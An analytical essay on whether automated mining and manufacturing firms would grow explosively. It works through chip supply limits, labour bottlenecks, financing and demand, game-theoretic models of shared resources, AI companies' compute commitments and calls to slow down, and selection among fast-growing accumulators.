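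*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States, estimates that if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, advanced chip capacity would grow by 17% or 18% a year instead of 14%. The engineer calls this a guess and applies it to the next two or three years. The estimated gain is small because EUV machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, a wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and engineers have to run real wafers to discover why some chips fail. Humanoid robots wouldn't help much, because these factories already run without people except for maintenance and repair.

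But waiting times alone can't hold growth down to 18%. If every new set in the steel company took two years to start work, the company would still grow at 0.33 a year and double in about 25 months. Slower growth would require another obstacle, such as suppliers who can't expand or don't want to. Patel thinks both are true at present. The EUV machine has a supply chain of more than ten thousand companies, and Zeiss, which makes its mirrors, probably has fewer than a thousand people on the work. But he also says these suppliers haven't tried to expand massively, because they don't believe the demand forecasts. They could afford to expand if buyers paid them more. The three and a half machines needed to make the chips for a $50 billion data centre cost only about $1.2 billion.

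Suppliers have since begun to believe the forecasts. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reported that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) quotes ASML's chief executive as expecting even that to fall short of demand, and the company is looking for ways to add more. If the increases apply to EUV machines, ASML would make about 118 in 2028, more than Patel forecast for 2030. Still, output that grows by 30% a year takes 2.6 years to double. An economy that doubles every year would eventually run short of chips unless robots could speed up ASML's supply chain.

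Chip makers could also go back to older manufacturing processes that don't need EUV machines. Patel thinks they might if computing became valuable enough, but the performance loss would be larger than the chips' raw speeds suggest. Large AI models run across many chips at once, and moving data between chips is much slower than moving it within one.

### Work that still needs people

Economists who expect slow growth often point to tasks that machines can't do. Charles Jones calls them weak links, because a chain of production can be no stronger than its weakest step. In his 2025 model of growth after AGI, Pascual Restrepo calls a task a *bottleneck* if output can't outgrow it indefinitely. Bara (2025) restates the definition in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*: if output grows without limit, either the amount of the task or the value of doing a little more of it must also grow without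 limit.

Restrepo assumes that enough computing can do any bottleneck task, so machines eventually take over all of them and labour's share of income falls towards zero. For a mining and smelting company, the more important question is what happens if one task still needs human workers.

Binder argues that a few tasks that are hard to automate would make little difference. In his example, 100 workers are spread evenly over twenty tasks, and machines take over nineteen of them. The 95 workers who did those tasks move to the last one, which now has 100 workers instead of five, so production can grow twentyfold before it needs more people. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects that people would by then have worked out how to automate the last task.

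The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on how much human work is left. If machines can't do a quarter of the work, output can grow at most fourfold, or two doublings. If they can't do half, it can double only once. The freed workers must also be able to do the remaining task, and a redundant truck driver may not be able to repair a high-voltage transformer. Binder's expectation about the last task is also a prediction that something will be invented, and the rest of his baseline avoids such predictions.

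The twentyfold limit holds only if nothing can replace the missing workers. A company short of repair crews can keep spare machines, or replace a broken robot instead of repairing it. A standard model of this makes output depend on machines to the power 0.95 and on people to the power 0.05, so more machines can always make up for fewer people, though less and less effectively. If the steel company worked like this with a fixed staff, the same 5% of human work would slow its growth gradually instead of stopping it. Its growth rate would fall from 0.70 to about 0.60 by the time it had twenty times as many sets, and to 0.48 after a thousandfold increase.

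Bara adapts Restrepo's model to reflect Moravec's paradox, the observation that handling objects and moving around, which people find easy, can take far more computing than mathematics or logic. This matters for mines because they depend on physical work. In Bara's numerical example, office work and physical work count equally, physical work takes ten million times as much computing, and the supply of computing grows by 22% a year. Machines could take over the office work after about 12 years and the physical work after about 92. These inputs are rough guesses, and the longer wait depends heavily on how fast computing grows. If the supply doubled every year, the wait would fall from 92 years to 27. Binder doubts that the gap exists, arguing that an AI that can do every remote job, including engineering and animation, would already have the spatial reasoning and real-time control to operate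 a robot.

### Paying for the machines

Someone has to pay for machines before they earn anything, and part of that money comes from workers' savings. Automation that cuts wages also cuts those savings, so it could undermine its own funding. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when automation would no longer depend on workers' savings. They divide income into what is earned by workers, by ordinary capital, and by "artificial labour", meaning AI and robots that work as people do but that an owner can buy and multiply. The economy reaches "breakaway" when savings from capital and artificial labour alone cover the cost of maintaining the system and automating the next tasks.

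For example, in an economy with an output of 100, owners might receive 40 from their machines and save half, while workers receive 60 and save a tenth. Total savings are 26, which covers the 24 needed for upkeep and further automation, but only because workers contribute 6. If automation then shifts 10 of income from workers to owners, the owners save 25 and can cover the 24 themselves. They could do so even if output fell to 97, as long as their machines still brought in 50.

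As that last case shows, automation can become self-financing while making the economy less productive, because income has moved to people whose savings pay for more automation. Edhan and Hellman also show that breakaway doesn't require full automation, and that a nearly automated economy might still rely on workers' savings. Their condition for breakaway doesn't specify when it would happen.

A shortage of savings would slow a new automated resource company more than an established one. Once the steel company is running, it pays for new sets with its own steel, so it doesn't need anyone's savings. The first such company needs outside money, and could struggle to raise it in a country where wages were already falling. But the shortage would probably only delay the process, since even 0.1% of national output would be enough to start it.

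### Finding buyers

A related objection is that people without wages can't buy what the machines make. Suppose the steel company's customers want 60 tonnes a year. The company can meet that demand with 22 sets, which produce 66 tonnes a year and need about 4 tonnes of that for replacements. If serving those customers is the company's only purpose, it should stop at 22 sets, however quickly it could build more.

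Human wants are large, but growth this fast would soon meet them. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or between three and seven years at the rates discussed here. New kinds of goods, such as the custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care Binder mentions, would extend that period. People would also need money to buy any of this, and once wages had disappeared, it would have to come from dividends or public payments.

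Companies can also sell to one another, as in Alexander's loop of steel and robots, so production could keep growing with hardly any household purchases. But investors normally pay for a steelworks because they expect somebody to want the steel or something another company makes from it. If they foresee a glut, they will stop investing before it arrives.

Governments have other reasons to buy. A state can order houses and hospitals for its citizens, or weapons for its army, and an arms race has no obvious point at which both sides have enough. Binder gives the example of two countries of equal size, each able to grow at 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first produces twice as much as the second after two years. A government that fears its neighbour could therefore want more factories whether or not anyone wants their products. A lack of demand is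 a serious limit on companies that serve households, probably within a decade of full automation, but it is a poor reason to expect states to stop expanding.

### The assumption that divides the two sides

A well-known forecast by a Nobel laureate estimated that AI would add about 1% to American output over ten years. Binder criticises it for in effect assuming that AI would not improve beyond its 2023 abilities. That criticism is fair, and AI's progress since then has strengthened it. But sceptical economists have a better argument that doesn't depend on that assumption.

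They can start by assuming full automation and adding up the delays. Electrification and construction time bring the growth rate down to about 0.40 a year. If people also consume part of the output, under Binder's assumptions about impatience and risk, the rate falls to about 0.20, and the economy doubles every three and a half years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for and against, defines explosive growth as ten times the current rate, which for a rich country means roughly 20% to 30% a year. So physical limits and ordinary consumption could together leave a fully automated economy near the bottom of that range.

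Measured growth could be lower still. As manufactured goods get cheaper, spending shifts to whatever remains scarce, such as land or the attention of a human nurse, and those things make up a larger share of national income. Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP. So an economist who forecasts modest GDP growth and an engineer who forecasts that steel production will double every two years might both be right.

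None of this slows physical growth to 2% or 3% a year. To expect growth that slow, sceptics must assume that people remain essential to some of the work of producing machines, metals, energy or buildings, that there is enough of this work to soon use up the spare labour, and that extra machines can't easily make up for the shortage. Binder assumes the opposite. This is the main disagreement, and neither input-output tables nor growth models can settle it, because it is about what robots will be able to do.

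Evidence on Binder's assumption should appear well before full automation. If the hours of human work needed for each tonne of steel or each new machine tool keep falling as robots improve, the assumption becomes more plausible. If those hours halve and then stay level for years, despite high wages and plenty of investment, the sceptics' forecast is probably better.

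## Testing whether expansion is a dominant strategy

A company that could double in size every year might still prefer not to. To test whether expansion is its dominant strategy, we list the companies, the choices open to each, and what each would get from every combination of choices. If the company would do better by holding back under even one combination of the other companies' choices, expansion isn't dominant.

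### Two mines on one aquifer

Suppose two automated mines pump water from the same aquifer, and each can either expand or hold back. Expanding earns a company $4 million a year but lowers the water table, which adds $3 million to each company's pumping costs. The table gives one company's payoff in millions of dollars. The numbers here and in the other worked examples are invented.

| | Rival holds back | Rival expands |
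|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 0 | −3 |
| Company expands | 1 | −2 |

If the rival holds back, expanding yields 1 instead of 0. If the rival expands, expanding yields −2 instead of −3. Expanding is better by 1 in both columns, so it is dominant. The rival faces the same table, so both expand and get −2, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

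A levy on expansion changes each company's choice if it is larger than the gain of 1 from expanding. With a levy of 1.5, a company that expands gets −0.5 if its rival holds back and −3.5 if its rival also expands. Holding back is now dominant, so both companies get 0 and neither pays the levy. But the levy has to cover both companies. If the rival operates in a country without one, it will expand, and the company subject to the levy will hold back and get −3.

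A regulator who doesn't know what an expansion earns should set the levy at 3, the harm each company does to the other. A levy of 1.5 would allow an expansion that earns 5 but costs the two companies 6 in total. A levy of 3 would prevent that expansion but still allow one that earns 7. If both companies make the second expansion, each makes 1 before the levy and loses 2 after it. The expansion is still worth having, but the companies come out ahead only if the government returns the revenue, for example by cutting another tax.

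More generally, the companies face a dilemma when an expansion earns more than it costs the company that makes it but less than it costs all of them together. Those earnings range from 3 to 6 with two companies on the aquifer and from 3 to 30 with ten, so the dilemma becomes much more likely as the number of users grows.

The case for a levy also depends on how expansion causes the rival's loss of 3. If expansion drains the rival's water, the loss is real and a levy prevents waste. If it only pushes down the price of steel, steel buyers gain what the companies lose. Mutual restraint would then be a cartel, and a levy to enforce it would make the companies richer at their customers' expense.

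### Two games in which expansion is not dominant

Small changes to the payoffs can give quite different results. Suppose a nearby town pays each company $2 million a year as long as the aquifer stays above a certain level, which it does only if neither company expands. If one company holds back, the other's best response is now to hold back too, since that pays 2 and expanding pays 1. Expanding is still the best response to a rival that expands. This is an assurance game, in which each company wants to do whatever the other does.

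Or suppose the town pays nothing, but the wells run dry if both companies expand, leaving each with −6. The companies are then playing a game of chicken. A company still gains by expanding alone, but if its rival expands, it does better to hold back and lose 3 than to expand and lose 6.

| Game | Neither expands | Only this company expands | Only the rival expands | Both expand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
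| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Assurance | 2 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Chicken | 0 | 1 | −3 | −6 |

In the assurance game, both companies expanding is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both holding back. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a company should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections could keep both companies small without a levy, because an inspector's report gives each company reason to believe that the other is holding back.

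Inspections work less well in chicken. In each equilibrium, one company expands while the other holds back, and each company wants to be the one that expands. A company can get the equilibrium it wants by making its own expansion hard to cancel. Suppose it signs a construction contract with a $4 million penalty for backing out. Depending on whether its rival holds back or expands, holding back would then pay −4 or −7, while expanding would still pay 1 or −6, so expansion is now dominant for that company. A rival that sees the contract in time should hold back. If both companies sign before seeing the other's contract, both expand and the wells run dry.

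A company may therefore seem certain to expand because it has signed contracts that penalise it for not expanding. Regulators have an easier job if they act before companies sign such contracts, because afterwards a levy would have to outweigh the penalties as well as the gains from expanding.

### Open access to fish, pasture and ore

Economists developed the theory of shared resources by studying fisheries. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that overfishing occurs because the sea yields no economic rent, or surplus over the cost of fishing. Any surplus disappears because anyone who sees it can send another boat.

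For example, suppose each boat in a fishery costs 2 a year to run and lands fish worth 10 minus the total number of boats. With four boats, each lands 6 and makes a profit of 4, for a total profit of 16. A fifth boat would make a profit of 3 for its owner, but it would reduce the catch of each of the other four by 1. Total profit would fall to 15, so a single owner of the fishery would stop at four. Under open access, the fifth boat goes out anyway, and others follow until there are eight, each landing just enough to cover its costs. The total catch is then a third smaller than it was with four boats.

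Fishing isn't a dominant strategy even here, because whether to send a boat depends on how many are already out. A ninth boat would land a catch of 1 and lose money.

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, told the better-known version, about a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets nearly all the proceeds from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so each one keeps adding animals. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Hardin credited the idea to lectures given in the 1830s but didn't mention Gordon, whom economists usually credit, along with Anthony Scott, with the modern theory.

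Adding animals seems to be a dominant strategy for Hardin's herdsman, because the gain from one more always exceeds his share of the damage. But that can't hold on a nearly bare pasture, where the new animal might starve. Gordon's fishery model accounts for this better, because the value of each boat falls as others arrive.

The two versions also suggest different remedies. Karpoff (2021) criticises Hardin for blaming free choice in a world of limits and recommending coercion. Gordon and the economists who followed him instead traced the problem to missing property rights. Gordon's diagnosis is more useful for a mining company, because whoever holds the only lease on an orebody loses by digging too fast.

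### A fishery that lasts for many years

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models fishing fleets that consider future years, which Gordon's boats don't. Each year every fleet takes some share of the stock, and the remainder grows into the next year's stock. In the example the paper solves, next year's stock is the remainder raised to a fixed power, the growth exponent. Each fleet values its catch by the logarithm, so a doubling is worth the same to a small fleet as to a large one. Each fleet also multiplies the value of each later year by a discount factor.

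The result depends only on the product of the exponent and the discount factor. A product of 0.9 could describe fish that partly recover each year, or a resource that doesn't grow at all, with an exponent of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The same calculation therefore works for companies that share an ore deposit.

Let *s* be the share of the ore that one company takes each year and *S* the share its rivals take together. Taking more now leaves less for later. A deposit that is 1% smaller next year lowers the company's take by 1% in every later year. After discounting, those losses are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. Apart from constants, the company's payoff is therefore

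ln *s* + 9 ln(1 − *s* − *S*)

This is largest when 1/*s* = 9/(1 − *s* − *S*), which gives

*s* = (1 − *S*)/10

So a company does best by taking a tenth of what its rivals leave. A single owner has no rivals, so it takes 10%. With two identical companies, *S* equals *s*, and each takes one eleventh. With ten, *S* is 9*s*, and each takes one nineteenth.

| Companies | Each takes per year | Together they take | Ore left after five years | Loss compared with an agreement |
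|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 59% | none |
| 2 | 9.1% | 18% | 37% | 23% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 53% | 2.4% | 98% |

The last column compares the outcome with that of an agreement to take 10% a year in total and share it equally. Having no agreement is as bad for two companies as having one and losing 23% of their take every year, and for ten companies the equivalent loss is nearly the whole take.

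These outcomes are Nash equilibria, but over-extraction is not a dominant strategy because the best share to take depends on how much the rivals take. The best share is 10% if they take nothing and 5% if they take half the ore.

That is less reassuring than it may sound. Under an agreement, each of two companies would take 5%, but a company's best response is to take more than 5% unless its rival takes more than half the deposit each year. If the companies could choose only between 5% and 9.1%, the larger share would be dominant. A two-by-two table can therefore turn an equilibrium strategy into a dominant one by leaving out most of the choices.

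Restraint by one company is also less effective because the others respond to it. If one of the ten stops mining, the other nine each raise their share from 5.3% to 5.6%. This replaces half of what the first company gave up, so the total falls only from 53% to 50%.

### Sharing the machines as well as the ore

In Levhari and Mirman's model, companies use up whatever they take. An automated resource company can instead turn its ore into more machines, so the next case is one where several owners can take from the growing stock of machines itself.

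*The Tragedy of the Commons and Economic Growth* (Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco, 1992) tries to explain why capital flows from poor countries to rich ones. In its model, several groups can each draw on a country's productive capital, for example through taxes and subsidies. Each can move what it takes to a private account abroad, which earns less but which nobody else can touch. A group may do this despite the lower return because the others can take what it leaves at home.

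Suppose two owners share a fleet of mining robots that grows at a rate of 0.70 a year if they leave it alone. Either owner can move robots to private land, where they multiply at only 0.40 a year. In equilibrium, each owner withdraws 0.30 of the fleet a year. A robot left in the shared fleet then earns an owner an expected return of 0.70 minus the 0.30 that the other owner takes, or 0.40, the same as on private land. After both withdrawals, the shared fleet grows at only 0.10 a year.

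Suppose a better design raises the fleet's own growth rate to 0.75. Each owner then withdraws 0.35, and growth after withdrawals falls to 0.05. Tornell and Philip Lane named this the voracity effect in their 1999 paper "The Voracity Effect". They used it to explain why some countries with several powerful groups grew more slowly after a windfall, such as a rise in the price of their exports.

This undermines the idea that competition over shared resources must lead to runaway growth. Open access encourages companies to extract ore quickly, but it also discourages them from reinvesting where others can take what the investment produces. Companies can sustain fast compound growth only if they can keep what they build. A government that enforces property rights could therefore slow the depletion of a shared deposit and speed up the growth of the companies that mine it.

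### When the threat of retaliation works

Companies that share an aquifer for decades can punish one another. Levhari and Mirman's model leaves out punishment because each fleet responds to the stock of fish, not to the others' past behaviour. *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution* (1982) includes it, using the theory of repeated games to analyse when a credible threat of retaliation can enforce cooperation.

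In the prisoner's dilemma on the aquifer, suppose each company promises to hold back until the other expands, and then to expand forever. A company that cheats gains 1 this year and loses 2 in every later year. If it values next year's money at a fraction *d* of this year's, cheating doesn't pay as long as

1 ≤ 2*d*/(1 − *d*)

which means that *d* must be at least one third. Most companies are far more patient than that. Expanding is dominant in any single year, but always expanding isn't dominant over many years, because it does worse than holding back against a rival that retaliates.

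The threat may not be credible, because once a company has cheated, both would be better off forgiving the breach and starting again. A company that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep to the agreement. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, applied history-dependent threats to Levhari and Mirman's fishery and gave conditions under which such threats lead to an efficient outcome. He also analysed which agreements would survive if the players could renegotiate after a breach.

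Fast growth makes retaliation less effective in two ways. First, it makes companies impatient. If money put into robots elsewhere grows by 0.70 a year, a dollar today becomes about two dollars next year, so *d* is about one half. That is above the minimum of one third, but that minimum applies only if the rival notices the cheating within a year. If detection takes two years, the cheat collects its gain twice and the punishment starts later, so *d* would have to be at least 0.58. In this example, the growth rate multiplied by the years to detection must stay below about 1.1. The rival therefore has about 19 months to detect cheating when growth is 0.70 a year, compared with 22 years when it is 0.05.

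The other is that the cheat grows before its rival responds. Suppose two equal companies agree to stay small and earn 50 a year each. If the agreement breaks down, both expand, competition reduces the value of the market from 100 to 60, and they divide it in proportion to their capacity. A cheat caught at once gets 30, so it would have earned more by keeping the agreement. But if its capacity doubles every year and the rival starts to respond only after a year, the cheat is twice as large and gets 40. With a two-year delay it gets 48, and with a three-year delay it gets 53, which is more than it earned under the agreement.

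From then on, the threat no longer deters cheating, because the rival can grow as fast as the cheat but never catches up. Patience normally supports cooperation, but here it makes cheating more attractive because the cheat keeps its advantage in every later year. In an industry that grows by 5% a year, a three-year head start would leave the cheat with only 32, and the threat would still deter cheating.

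This example assumes that the rival can retaliate only by expanding. The rival could also refuse to sell parts to the company that cheats, or ask a court to shut the new mine, and the court's power doesn't shrink as that company grows. Frequent inspections would also help. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities that had preserved shared resources for generations with monitoring and graduated penalties, but their herds and fleets didn't double every year, so her findings may not apply to companies that grow that fast.

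### The AI companies' spending on computing

No automated resource company exists to test, but AI companies are in a similar position. They are spending heavily on capacity while their rivals do the same, and people often say that no company can safely leave the race. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures because it is preparing to sell shares to the public.

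Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports figures from Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, and the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that another amendment on 10 November raised the total, and that $70.7 billion of it falls due in the twelve months after September. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

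Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to pay its bills, although it also has a large reserve of cash and credit. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay much of what it owes no matter how little its customers use its models, and that many customers can leave with little or no notice.

These figures describe only one of the four combinations in the payoff table, the one in which everybody expands. They don't show what Anthropic would earn if it held back, or if its rivals did, so they can't establish that expansion is dominant.

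Anthropic's quarterly results give some hints about how rivals affect the payoff from expansion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the two quarters, and suggests that competitors' price cuts may be part of the reason. Anthropic also bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which costs significantly more than computing under long contracts. If rivals are driving prices down and bidding for the same chips, expansion pays less when they expand too, as in the game of chicken or Gordon's fishery.

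Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million for the quarter included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss does not prove that expansion had stopped being profitable.

The long contracts work like the construction contract in the game of chicken. Once a company owes the money whether or not it uses the computing, it saves little by holding back, so expansion may look dominant after it signs even if it wasn't before. Some of the commitments are less binding, however. 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic更新招股书*, an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai, that about $213.8 billion, roughly a quarter of the total announced on 2 November, carries termination rights or preconditions such as a partner's financing or regulatory approval.

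Profit may also be the wrong measure of Anthropic's payoff. Anthropic's *S-1/A-1* says the company is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated mission. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to slow how quickly AI models become more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but he says that limits on the pace of progress need coordination across the industry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, similarly reads the October version of the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down alone and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI.

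*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that leaders of some of the other large AI companies joined the call within days. Such public statements are poor evidence of whether the companies are in an assurance game, in which Anthropic would hold back if it could trust the others to do so, or a prisoner's dilemma. Companies in either game would call for joint restraint, because they prefer 0 to −2. The games differ in what each company would do once it was certain that the others had slowed down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes both embedded evaluators and legal speed limits. Evaluators alone might be enough in an assurance game, while a prisoner's dilemma would need the speed limits, with penalties attached.

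Antitrust law could keep the companies racing even if all of them would rather slow down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when the benefit is clear. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Regulators have good reason to be suspicious, since an agreement to limit output for safety looks much like an agreement to raise prices.

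People disagree about slowing down partly because they expect different things from rivals. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. His plan depends on China preferring a joint slowdown to a race, and China could prefer this whether or not expansion is dominant for governments. If expansion is dominant, a deal would also need inspections and a penalty for breaking it.

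A steel company has less reason to race than an AI company. An AI company that gets ahead may be able to use its models to build better ones, so a rival that falls behind could lose its whole business. Large and small steel producers sell at the same price, and each new mill lowers that price for all of them. Automated resource companies that sell steel for profit should therefore find expansion less attractive as their rivals expand, unless size lowers their costs or a state pays them to grow regardless of the price.

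## Testing whether faster growers displace slower ones

Even if most steel companies stay small because the market is glutted, a few will expand anyway. Their owners may be unusually patient, a government may pay them to grow, or someone may have set the reinvestment rate at 100% years ago and never changed it. These companies make up more of the industry every year and could end up owning nearly all of it. This is a selection argument of the kind biologists use. It doesn't require any company to think about its rivals, so it could hold even if expansion is nobody's dominant strategy. Andrew Critch, who described the production web, expects pure accumulators to win this kind of competition.

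### How quickly a generous company falls behind

Suppose two copies of the steel company each start with one set of machines. As before, a set produces 3 tonnes of steel a year, building a new set takes 4 tonnes, and 5% of sets wear out each year. The first company reinvests all its output and grows at 0.70 a year. The second gives people a share *c* of its output and reinvests the rest, so it grows at 0.75(1 − *c*) − 0.05. The first company's growth rate is therefore higher by 0.75*c*, and it is ten times larger than the second after 2.303/(0.75*c*) years, where 2.303 is the natural logarithm of 10.

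If the second company spends 1% of its output on people, it falls behind by ten to one in about 300 years. If it spends half, that takes about six years.

The 300-year figure is misleading, though, because by then the first company would have grown by a factor of about 10^93, and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. The companies would run out of room long before that, so a better measure is how far behind the second company is when they do. The table gives the first company's lead after it has grown a thousandfold, which takes ten years, and a billionfold, which takes thirty.

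| Share spent on people | Years until ten to one | Lead after thousandfold growth | Lead after billionfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 307 | 1.08 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 |
| 10% | 31 | 2.1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 50% | 6 | 40 to 1 | 66,000 to 1 |

A company can therefore spend 1% on people and lose almost nothing. If the economy grew to a thousand times today's size, that 1% could be ten times today's entire output. Small differences in technique would matter more than small differences in how much companies give away. A company that gives away 1% can keep up with a rival that gives away nothing if its sets produce 3.03 tonnes and the rival's produce 3.

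It also matters whether the company gives people a share of its output or a fixed amount. Suppose it gives them 1.5 tonnes a year, which is half its output at the start, and never gives more. The company grows slowly at first, but 1.5 tonnes soon becomes a negligible part of its output, and its size settles at about 46% of its rival's. Supporting a fixed number of people at a fixed standard of living therefore reduces a company's size relative to its rival only for a time, after which the ratio holds steady, but the ratio keeps falling if their incomes have to rise with the economy.

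### Owners who save the most

The same arithmetic applies to the people who own the companies. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a simple case in which everyone gets about equally good investment advice from AI. Everyone's wealth then grows at the same rate, so its distribution stays roughly fixed.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) why shares probably wouldn't stay fixed. For them to stay fixed, people would also have to save the same fraction of their income, and the rich have tended to save more than the poor. The rich have often earned higher returns as well, partly because some investments are open only to large investors. In an economy that needs workers, saving by the rich tends to limit its own effect on inequality, because extra capital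 earns a lower return and pushes up wages. Once machines can do the work, the return stays high and the biggest savers' share of wealth grows.

Trammell and Patel conclude that, without redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to people who were rich at the start, saved most of their income and took the right amount of risk. To see why the amount of risk matters, suppose a mining venture is equally likely to triple an owner's stake or lose it within a year. An owner who bets all their wealth each year has an expected gain of 50% a year, but less than one chance in a thousand of surviving ten years. An owner who bets a quarter of their wealth each year gains 50% in a good year and loses 25% in a bad one, which comes to about 6% a year over a long run. A quarter is the bet set by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Selection therefore favours owners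 who grow steadily for a long time, and many of the most aggressive ones go bankrupt.

### Why it matters who owns the empty ground

So far the faster company hasn't taken anything from the slower one, whose owners may be content with a smaller share of a larger economy. But if both companies want the same land, the faster one could grow at the slower one's expense.

Suppose two companies each own a site with room for 1,000 sets. The one that reinvests everything fills its site in about ten years, and the one that spends half fills its site in about 21, after which they are the same size. Now suppose they share one unowned site with room for 2,000 sets, and each company keeps the spots it builds on. The site is full in about 11 years, when the first company has 1,966 sets and the second has 34. The growth rates are the same in both cases, but the slower company ends up smaller only when the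 land is unowned at the start.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models the settlement of other stars, where almost everything is unclaimed, and suggests that companies moving into new products might behave similarly. "Seeds" land on "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so each belongs to whoever arrives first. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonists vary in how they behave, and that the process has gone on long enough for the fastest to separate from the rest.

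Colonists at the front then have to travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. If a seed travels a distance *x* and each generation takes a time *T*, they behave as if they were solving this problem:

maximise *x*/*T*, subject to *R*/(*CA*) ≥ 1

*R* is the amount of resources a colony has accumulated by the time it launches, *C* is the amount it uses per seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. *R*/(*CA*) is the average number of surviving offspring per colony. If it is below one, the line dies out.

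An example with invented numbers shows why colonies at the front end up with exactly one surviving seed on average. Suppose a colony can launch two seeds after one year, and that the number doubles each year after that. The trip to the next star takes ten years, and one seed in 32 survives it. A colony that waits six years launches 64 seeds, and two arrive 16 years after the colony was founded. A colony that waits five years launches 32, and one arrives after 15 years. The second colony has fewer descendants, but they reach the next star first. A colony that waited only four years would average half a surviving seed, so its line would soon disappear from the front. Hanson's reasoning is that colonists who produce more survivors than they need could have left earlier, and that others will leave earlier and get ahead of them.

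In Hanson's model, colonists stay at the front only if they use all their resources for growth or speed. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He acknowledges that the model barely covers slower waves of colonists with different preferences, or how colonies might coordinate.

Hanson's later chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* gives at least a 5% chance that the assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. It argues that coordination could still prevent the race while the region near Earth is growing or innovating quickly, because richer and more advanced latecomers can overtake anyone who breaks away. Once growth there slows, the leaders are too far away to reach. Mines on Earth never get out of reach, since a government can send inspectors to any of them within days. For companies on Earth, the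 assumption about property rights is probably the weakest part of his argument.

### Expanding first and spending later

The calculations above compare a company that reinvests everything with one that starts spending immediately. But a company that wants to benefit people could reinvest everything until there is nothing left to claim, and only then start spending.

The steel company has a strong case for waiting. If it gives away half its output from the start, it hands out about 114 tonnes over ten years. If it reinvests everything for ten years, it ends up with nearly 1,100 sets. It could then hold its size steady and give away 114 tonnes in the next two weeks. It also keeps pace with a rival that pursues only growth, because both companies reinvest everything during those ten years.

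Settlers in space could do this too. An instruction to build good places to live after the race is over would take up a tiny part of a probe's memory. If it slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. This lag would eventually be decisive if space were unlimited, but the race has an end because the universe is expanding and galaxies beyond a certain distance are out of reach. Hanson agrees that colonists can divert a tiny fraction of resources from places far behind the front and stay competitive for a long time. Such settlers could repopulate everything the front has passed.

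It is less clear how many resources the racers would use up before they got to that point, but *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) finds that they wouldn't need to use many, because extra resources add very little speed near the speed of light. If a civilisation turns a share *f* of its resources into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them, the probes reach √(1 − *f*²) of the speed of light. With *f* at one half, they reach 87% of light speed. A rival with five times the resources could send the same number of probes at 99.5% of light speed, but they would arrive only 13% sooner.

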